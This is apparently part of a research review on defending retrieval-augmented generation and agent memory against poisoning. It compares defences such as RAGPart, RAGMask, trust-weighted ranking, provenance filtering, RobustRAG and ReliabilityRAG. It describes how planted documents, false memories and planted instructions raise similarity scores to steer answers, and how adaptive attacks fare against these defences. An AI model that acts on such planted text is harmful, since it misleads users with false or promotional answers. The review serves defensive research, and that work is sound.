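TrustRAG did more harm than the PoisonedRAG attack in a test on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with 30 correct texts added per question. Without a defence, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time and the system answered 89% of questions correctly. With TrustRAG, the attack succeeded 6% of the time and accuracy fell to 53%. The added correct texts had already provided most of the protection, and TrustRAG discarded many of them.

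The benchmark used existing attacks without adapting them to the defences, so its success rates are closer to a best case for the defender.

### Partitioning and masking documents

Planted text often gets its high similarity score from one short stretch of words. Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defences that try to reduce that stretch's effect on the score while still scoring the rest of the document for relevance.

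RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and embeds each one. It then averages the embeddings of every combination of k fragments, runs a search for each combination, and selects the documents that appear most often in the results. With N = 5 and k = 3, it runs ten searches.

Averaging dilutes a stretch that scores well by itself. If one fragment has a dot product of 0.9 with the query and the others have 0.1, a combination that includes the first fragment scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore assume that a combination is dangerous only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. For a document with m poisoned fragments, the number of dangerous combinations is

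x = C(N, k) − C(N − m, k) − m × C(N − m, k − 1)

The second term counts the combinations with no poisoned fragment, and the third counts those with exactly one. If two of five fragments are poisoned and k is 3, then x = 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. Three of the ten searches are at risk, so a majority vote should keep the document out. If three fragments are poisoned, x rises to 7 and the vote fails. The calculation is only a guide, because a system that returns several documents may select one that did not win a majority.

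RAGMask retrieves more search results than it needs, hides a short stretch of each text and recomputes the similarity score. If the score falls by more than a set amount, it removes that stretch. It repeats this along the whole text, then ranks the results again by the text that remains.

The researchers tested both defences with four embedding models on Natural Questions and FiQA. They counted an attack as successful if the search returned at least one irrelevant document that the attacker had altered to match the question. The table shows the results for the most fluent attack, averaged across the four models, alongside the share of questions for which the search found a relevant document when there was no attack.

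| Defence | Attack success, Natural Questions | Attack success, FiQA | Relevant document found, Natural Questions | Relevant document found, FiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 89.5% | 74.0% | 58.5% |
| RAGPart | 5.3% | 8.8% | 49.3% | 39.0% |
| RAGMask | 6.8% | 6.0% | 60.8% | 43.8% |

Both defences stopped most attacks, including simpler ones that the table leaves out. However, the results contradict the abstract's claim that the defences preserve the system's usefulness. With RAGPart, the search failed on a third of the questions for which it had previously found a relevant document. With RAGMask, it failed on between a fifth and a quarter of them. With ANCE on Natural Questions, RAGPart reduced the share of questions for which the search found a relevant document from 55% to 18%. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate, but these losses reflect the same kind of error.

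The losses follow from how the defences work. If a long bicycle manual has one paragraph about squeaky brakes, RAGPart dilutes that paragraph just as it dilutes planted words. RAGMask may remove "brakes squeal" from a genuine answer because hiding those words sharply lowers the answer's score.

The RAGMask row also combines two versions of the defence, because the researchers hid one token at a time when measuring ordinary searches and ten at a time when measuring attacks. A separate test on FiQA used ten-token stretches for both.

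| RAGMask setting | Relevant document found | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| Removes stretches after a small drop in score | 66% | 7% |
| Requires a larger drop | 73% | 28% |
| Requires a much larger drop | 74% | 49% |

An operator therefore has to choose between nearly normal search and strong protection. It is unclear why attack success fell from 95% without the defence to 57% at a setting so lenient that the defence should have removed almost nothing.

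Neither defence can stop a text that simply states a false answer. A text that places Mount Everest in Spain matches a question about Everest's location as well as the correct text does, with no specially added words. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch it, because the similarity score measures what a text is about, not whether it is true.

They also argue that an attacker would find it hard to adapt to RAGPart, but they didn't test such an attack. They gave an existing attack on Multilingual E5 more computing time, which raised its success rate from 16% to 90% without a defence. With either defence, the rate stayed at or below 6%. This shows that the defences resist an attacker who uses more computing time, but that attacker may still know nothing about the defence.

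Chang and colleagues tested a cruder method that masks tokens at random, and it made almost no difference to their attack. They also tested paraphrasing and a perplexity filter, and every defence they tested failed against an adaptive attacker. They didn't test RAGPart or RAGMask.

### Screening with a language model

A language model can check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Unlike a perplexity filter, it could detect that a comment recommends an unknown product for no clear reason.

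Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov calculated what this would cost in the three research agents they studied, at one extra model call per text.

| System | Extra calls per question, user-generated pages only | Extra calls per question, all pages |
|---|---|---|
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Screening only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening everything would add 33% to 61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable, but that version screens only sites that the operator has listed as user-generated. The study measured how many calls screening adds but not how much planted text it catches, so the results don't show whether either version is worth the extra calls.

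A small model trained for the task would be cheaper per call, but Zhang and colleagues see three obstacles: no labelled collection of planted and genuine comments exists to train it on, it would always lag behind new methods of manipulation, and it would discard honest comments that mention a brand. If screening wrongly rejected even 5% of genuine pages, STORM would lose 1.4 of the 28.4 pages it retrieves for a typical question.

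A planted comment that passes the screen once will probably pass again when another user asks about the same topic. So a screen that catches 90% of planted texts could still fail in almost every run that retrieves one of the remaining 10%.

Checking the finished report doesn't look promising either. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.86, against 0.72 between clean reports on different questions about the same topic. The other two systems showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that manipulated reports don't stand out, but the comparison is uneven, since two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. In practice, a defender also wouldn't know which report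 was clean.

### Training retrievers on planted text

The defences so far work around an embedding model that gives planted text a high score. Adversarial training tries to change the model itself. Embedding models typically learn from a question, a right passage and several wrong ones, and training reduces a penalty such as

penalty = −ln(e^(10a) / (e^(10a) + e^(10b) + …))

where a is the similarity score of the right passage and b and any further terms are the scores of the wrong ones. The number 10 is an adjustable setting. If the right passage scores 0.80 and the only wrong one 0.50, the penalty is about 0.05, and the model has little left to learn. Adversarial training adds planted text to the wrong passages. If that text scores 0.85, the penalty jumps to about 0.99, and training pushes the planted text's score down.

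The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce enough planted text. Li, Lupart and colleagues used their faster method to generate more of it, and in their preliminary results, training on this text reduced attack success without harming ordinary retrieval. That would be a better trade-off than RAGPart or RAGMask offers. But a model trained on one attack's texts may learn to recognise only that attack, and preliminary results can't establish that it resists other attacks or an attacker who adapts to the defence.

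Zhang, Xin and colleagues also call for adversarial training, because all three retrievers they compared were vulnerable. They attribute the vulnerability to training that rewards similarity to the right passage but includes no planted text.

Ordinary differences between embedding models may also matter. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested embedding models built from large language models, using one set of questions to optimize the planted documents and another to test them. How often a planted document reached the top 20 varied substantially with the model, the dataset and the number of documents planted. A model that resists the attack on one corpus may therefore not resist it on another, so an operator would have to test the model on the corpus it will search.

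Plain false answers also remain the hardest case for training. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest training on more wrong passages that closely resemble right ones. But to rank the text about Everest in Spain below the correct one, the embedding model would have to learn where Everest is, along with every other fact an attacker might change.

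## Tests of provenance filtering and trust-weighted ranking

A fluent comment praising a brake spray that does not exist can pass every check on its wording, so some defences rely on where a text came from. Provenance filtering admits or excludes text by its origin. Trust-weighted ranking combines relevance with a score for the source's reliability.

Researchers use the word provenance for four different facts about a text. Suppose the comment about the spray is in a Reddit thread.

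- The site is Reddit, which hosts careful repair advice and advertising side by side.
- The author is the account that posted the comment, which may be ten years old or ten minutes old.
- Write permission is the set of people who could have put text there. On a forum that means almost anyone with an account, and in a manufacturer's manual it means the manufacturer's staff.
- A verifiable record of origin is proof, such as a digital signature, that a particular party published exactly this text. Most web pages carry no such record.

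### From lists of sites to trust scores

The simplest filters are allowlists, which admit only the sources they name, and blocklists, which admit everything except the sources they name. An allowlist keeps out a planted page on a new site, but it also keeps out legitimate pages on any site nobody thought to add. An attacker can get past a blocklist by using a site that isn't on it.

A trust score allows degrees of trust, although applying a cut-off reduces it to a list of accepted sources. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system built for a 2025 evaluation at TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. One of its filters kept the top three documents that a language model judged relevant and whose web domain scored at least 0.7 in a published set of trust ratings. Domains missing from the ratings scored 0, so the filter treated them like the least trustworthy sites.

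Search engines faced the same problem with web spam. In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, which starts from a small set of pages that experts have checked and passes trust along their links. A checked page with a trust of 1 and four outgoing links might pass about 0.21 to each linked page, which passes a smaller amount to the pages it links to. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to spam. It doesn't protect against text that a stranger adds to a good page, because the page keeps its score.

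*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a RAG corpus. It estimates trust from the relations between documents and ranks each document by

ranking score = α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity

where α sets how much trust counts. The system also shows the language model each document's trust score and tells it to rely more on documents with higher scores.

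### Trusting the site or trusting the author

Suppose a system multiplies relevance by trust, gives any unknown site or author a trust score of 0.2, and passes two texts to the model. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Text about squeaky brakes | Relevance | Site trust | Relevance × site trust | Author trust | Relevance × author trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page on an unknown site | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
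| Honest mechanic's new blog | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Planted comment on a trusted forum | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Repair guide on a cycling site | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Manufacturer's manual | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

Ranking by relevance alone would select the planted page and the mechanic's blog. Weighting by site trust moves the planted page far down, but the planted comment ranks second, behind the repair guide, because of the forum's reputation. Weighting by author trust excludes the comment too, so the system selects the guide and the manual. This requires scoring each comment separately, since a thread has many authors.

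The mechanic's blog is at a disadvantage under both kinds of trust. With a trust of 0.2, even a perfectly relevant page scores only 0.2, so the blog can't outrank the manual however well it is written. Raising the default trust for newcomers to 0.7 would lift the blog to 0.64, just above the manual, but it would also lift the planted page to 0.67. The system needs some evidence to tell the two newcomers apart before it can raise one's score without raising the other's.

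Weighting results by author trust also fails if the planted comment comes from an account with a good record. An author trust of 0.8 would put the comment back in second place.

One refinement is to make trust depend on the question. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) proposes judging whether the producer of a text is a suitable source for the information used, instead of grading only the category of site. It also proposes checking whether the information is current and verifiable. A brake manufacturer would then count as a good source on how to fit its pads but a poor one on whether they are the best to buy.

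### Blocking user-generated sites

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested site filtering by blocking all results from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora in Co-STORM's searches. They ran all 176 of their questions with and without the block.

Exposure through those eight sites ends by construction, because the agent never receives their pages. The experiment therefore measured only the cost.

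| Average per question | No block | Sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Entries in the agent's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

With blocking, report quality fell by 0.04 points, only 1% of the rating scale. Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error, so the drop could be due to chance. They write in the abstract that blocking degrades report quality, but in the body of the paper they call the measured changes small.

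They also doubt that their measures would detect a real loss. A 7-billion-parameter language model rated each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and they suspect its ratings mostly reflect how well the report-writing model writes. The diversity measure compares embeddings, which may miss what is distinctive about a first-person account. These doubts are reasonable and weaken the evidence, but they don't prove the claim that quality suffers, which remains plausible.

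An average over 176 questions could also hide a large loss on a few of them. Someone who asks how to cancel a Comcast contract may learn more from a customer who managed it last week than from the company's help page. Ratings from readers who had recently tried to cancel could measure that difference better than general quality ratings.

The effect of blocking also depends on the agent. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements when it lost pages, so an agent that fetched the next search results might end up with more sources. OmniThink retrieves so few pages that blocking would leave it with only four or five per question.

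Losses would also differ widely between commercial services, at least among the pages they cite. Gemini Deep Research would lose 12.1% of those pages and OpenAI Deep Research 0.4%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed list of eight sites misses other sites where the public can write, and sites that an attacker has broken into. The list also omits all three Chinese platforms that carried the promotion network traced in *GEOHUNTER*.

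### Signals from accounts and platforms

Tang and colleagues argue that the accounts behind promotional articles are a better target for filtering than the articles, because vendors can change the wording quickly. Their best example is the bicycle campaign, in which 71 of the 80 new articles from the first days of September 2026 dropped the ranking format that the campaign had used for months. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new kind of headline, 16 had posted rankings for the same brand in August. A filter trained on ranking headlines would have missed the articles in the new format, but the accounts' posting history would still have identified many of the accounts.

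The rule for recognising network accounts had 92.3% precision and recall. It found 60 of the 65 network accounts in the labelled sample, but correctly excluded only two of the seven ordinary accounts. With so few ordinary accounts in the sample, the true share it would exclude could be anywhere from 8% to 64%.

The test result is too uncertain to support using the rule as a filter. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to a promotion network. If the rule performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 92 network accounts and about 7,100 ordinary ones. It would probably do much better in practice, though the test can't show how much, because the seven ordinary accounts in the test all came from searches for the network's clients, and most users never post about such brands.

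Single signals are unreliable too. According to the researchers' labels, 68% of the network's main accounts on Bilibili published a paid promotion as their first article, and 96% published one within 90 days. An account-history score could use this pattern. Account age alone would mislead more easily, since 250 accounts had old registrations but first posted in 2024 or later, and another 69 resumed posting after at least a year of silence. Audience size is informative on Bilibili, where the typical network account has nine followers and the typical genuine news outlet in the sample has 913, but on Baijiahao the typical network account has thousands.

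Tang and colleagues recommend that AI search providers weigh the history of the publishing account as well as the site. They also want providers to merge near-identical headlines and copies on different sites, and to treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence. Recognising copies matters because most of the assistants they studied reached the network mainly through copies on other sites, and the original account's score doesn't apply to a copy unless the system recognises it. Platforms can screen accounts better because they can compare posts across all their users and see login data that outsiders can't. Tang and colleagues didn't test any of these recommendations as defences.

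AI search providers reveal little about how they use such signals. OpenAI names reliability as one aim of its ranking, and Google's spam policies cover AI answers, but neither company says in those documents how much a site's reputation counts or whether a comment's rank depends on who wrote it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a planted comment failed because of a trust score, a spam filter or ordinary competition from other results.

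### How much weight to give trust

A trust score has to carry enough weight to offset planted text's higher similarity score, but not so much that relevance stops mattering. *Utility Under Attack* tested this balance in Aegis, an open-source memory system for agents. The study's author works for Aegis's developer.

Aegis labels a stored memory as trusted if it came from the user's own messages and untrusted if it came from web pages, tool output or other agents. The label doesn't depend on whether the memory is true. The planted memories were false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, phrased to resemble the questions. They made up 1.2% of the memories and lowered the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A four-stage filter that inspects the content of new memories rejected none of the 360 planted ones, so any protection had to come from ranking.

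The ranking adds a bonus to the weighted similarity score of memories from trusted channels. At the default setting, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The planted memories had gained 0.32 in similarity from their phrasing, so they still ranked above the trusted ones, and the defence made no measurable difference.

A higher setting restored much of the accuracy, but mainly by shutting out untrusted text. Similarity could now add at most 0.45 to the score, and an untrusted memory lost 0.245. An untrusted memory with a similarity of 0.90 therefore scored only as high as a trusted one with a similarity of 0.36:

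0.45 × 0.90 − 0.245 = 0.16 = 0.45 × 0.36

Whether the higher setting helps depends on where the useful information comes from. In a test where most untrusted memories were harmless and the answers were in trusted ones, it raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. In another test, where the answers arrived through untrusted channels, the system retrieved no memory containing the evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

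The paper concludes that no setting of this kind of added score is usable under the conditions tested. That conclusion is convincing for Aegis, because the attacker's gain in similarity was about as large as the differences between genuine memories. It may not hold for a search engine that grades millions of sites on a finer scale than trusted and untrusted. But an agent that researches products gets nearly all its evidence from outsiders, and the higher setting failed completely in that case.

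The paper proposes limiting how many retrieval slots untrusted text can take. For example, a system that retrieves ten memories could allow at most three untrusted ones. Useful web content could still reach the model, but planted text couldn't fill the whole top-k. Planted text could still take one of the three untrusted slots, and the developer hasn't built or tested this design.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a small test with 110 ordinary documents and 10 planted ones. Reranking by source reliability raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The average reliability score of the results rose from 0.737 to 0.863, but ranking by reliability will almost always raise that score. A corpus of 120 documents with known reliability scores is also much easier to rank than the web, where assigning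 the scores is most of the problem.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a defence for long answers, gives trust a deliberately small role. It scores each claim by how many independent sources support it, with smaller contributions from the quality of the web domain and the search rank:

claim score = ln(1 + supporters) + 0.5 × (domain trust) + (a small term for rank)

Domain trust ranges from 0.20 to 0.90, so it can change the score by at most 0.35. The first supporting source adds 0.69, and the paper argues that trust therefore can't outweigh agreement between sources. This is true for the first two supporting sources, but the third adds only 0.29, which is less than the 0.35 that trust can change.

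The design doesn't shut out newcomers, because an unknown site can win if others agree with it. Its weakness is that it depends on those supporters being independent. A paid network that publishes one claim through many accounts and on several sites can look like broad agreement, so Tang and colleagues want systems to count coordinated pages as one source.

### Write controls and records of origin

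The owner of a private document store can control who adds text to it, unlike the operator of a web search engine. Suppose a bike shop keeps its repair manuals in a folder that only two employees can edit and keeps its customer messages elsewhere. If the agent searches only the manuals when it answers a repair question, outsiders would have to get past the folder's access controls to plant text in the results.

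The protection doesn't cover outside text that the store takes in. If an employee saves a customer's message in the manuals folder, the message gets the folder's trust level and search ranking. Most poisoning experiments give the attacker write access from the start, so they can't measure how much write controls help.

Provenance is harder to track when an agent can write to its own memory. In Aegis, a program can't give text a higher trust level than its own, though it can choose a lower one. But *Utility Under Attack* cites a proof by Louck that trust labels based on a text's content or its history of processing are not enough. For example, an agent might summarise an untrusted page and store the summary as its own note. If the system then labels the note as trusted, any false claim it repeats from the page will be treated as trusted too.

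According to Louck, a secure system has to label text with its origin when the text is first written, in a form that later steps can't change. The system may raise the text's trust level only when other sources corroborate it. Louck's design reportedly stopped every attack tested without reducing legitimate use.

A secure record of origin shows who wrote a text, but not whether it is true. For example, a spray manufacturer can put a valid signature on a false claim about its own spray.

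### Guarantees based on agreement

Some planted text will pass any of these filters, so other defences limit how much a few planted texts can change the answer. These defences act after retrieval, so they don't lower the exposure rate, but they can guarantee that limit.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that answers from each retrieved text separately and combines the results. It guarantees a minimum quality for the answer to a particular question, provided the attacker controls no more than a stated number of the retrieved texts. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence in full.

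The idea is easiest to see in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the system retrieves ten texts and the attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine text. Of the nine genuine texts left, six support answer A, two support answer B and one is no help. The planted text can raise B's total only to three, so A wins whatever the planted text contains. In general, the answer is safe if

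(votes for the leading answer) − (votes for the next answer) > (number of planted texts)

Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG counts the keywords in them and ignores those that few answers share. Each retrieved text can add at most one to a keyword's count. A second version has the model read each text separately and combines the resulting next-word probabilities.

The guarantee covers only some questions. With Mistral-7B as the model and one planted text among ten, the keyword version answered 71% of RealtimeQA's news questions correctly when there was no attack, and the guarantee covered 38%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 61% and 26%. Accuracy under two actual attacks was 72% on RealtimeQA and 62% to 64% on Natural Questions, so those attacks did far less damage than the worst case the guarantee allows for. When half the texts were planted, the guarantee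 covered no questions.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system in these tests, far less than the factor of 12 that Zhou and colleagues measured. The difference suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on how an operator runs the separate model calls.

Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank because an attacker can manipulate it. But Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that a high rank is some evidence of reliability because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades.

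The system also has the model answer from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The first model writes the final answer from that group alone. Checking every possible group among 20 documents takes milliseconds.

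The table gives accuracy on 500 questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and one document among ten containing a planted instruction.

| Defence | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well as a system with no defence. It compared especially well with RobustRAG on short biographies, where RobustRAG's keywords lose much of the detail. Without an attack, biographies scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence.

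The guarantee is that the chosen group will very probably contain no planted document, and the chance of failure shrinks quickly as the number of documents grows. It holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the contradiction checker seldom errs. For it to hold with ten documents, two of them planted, the checker can wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine answers in at most about 6% of cases. If it does so in 6% of cases, it can miss at most about 14% of the contradictions between genuine and planted answers.

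These conditions are stricter than they look, because the guarantee holds only for large numbers of documents and the limit on false contradictions gets tighter as documents are added. The checker classified about 91% of sentence pairs correctly in a standard test and 70% in a deliberately hard one. Not all of its errors would count against these limits, but the figures don't show that it meets them.

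The one-fifth limit also applies only to documents relevant to the question. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues used, 26% of the documents for a typical RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word. If those are the relevant ones, ten results include two or three relevant documents, and one planted document would exceed a fifth of the relevant set.

For longer lists of results, the system repeatedly draws small samples of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the answers from the samples. In a test with 50 documents per question, the final selection included the planted document for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and less than 1% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues also tested one attack adapted to the contradiction checker. It raised the 61% figure to 72% but didn't lower the accuracy of the answers. They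 acknowledge that other adaptive attackers might do better.

So the defence is weakest when planted text ranks first, which is what corpus poisoning tries to achieve. The tests also don't show that rank measures reliability, because Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results with a reranker that scores relevance, then put the planted document at positions they chose. Such a reranker might rank a planted text high if it closely matches the question. Rank is better evidence of reliability when it comes from a search engine that weighs a site's reputation.

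The extra time was modest. With Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten documents and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50.

Both methods work best on questions with one correct answer. A report on the best brunch restaurants has no single answer, and a page that adds an invented restaurant may not contradict any other page. Shen and colleagues recognise a related problem. When honest sources disagree on a question, their system would favour the view of the highest-ranked documents.

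*PRA-RAG* (2026) provides a guaranteed limit on how far planted texts can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved texts. This may suit long answers better than counting keywords, though the method mainly targets false information rather than hidden instructions.

Checking whether sources agree doesn't help when too few of them are genuine. Xiang and colleagues state that a reliable answer requires more useful genuine texts than planted ones, unless the model can rely on its own knowledge. Only one genuine page explains the discontinued folding bike's hinge, so a single planted page is enough to tie the vote.
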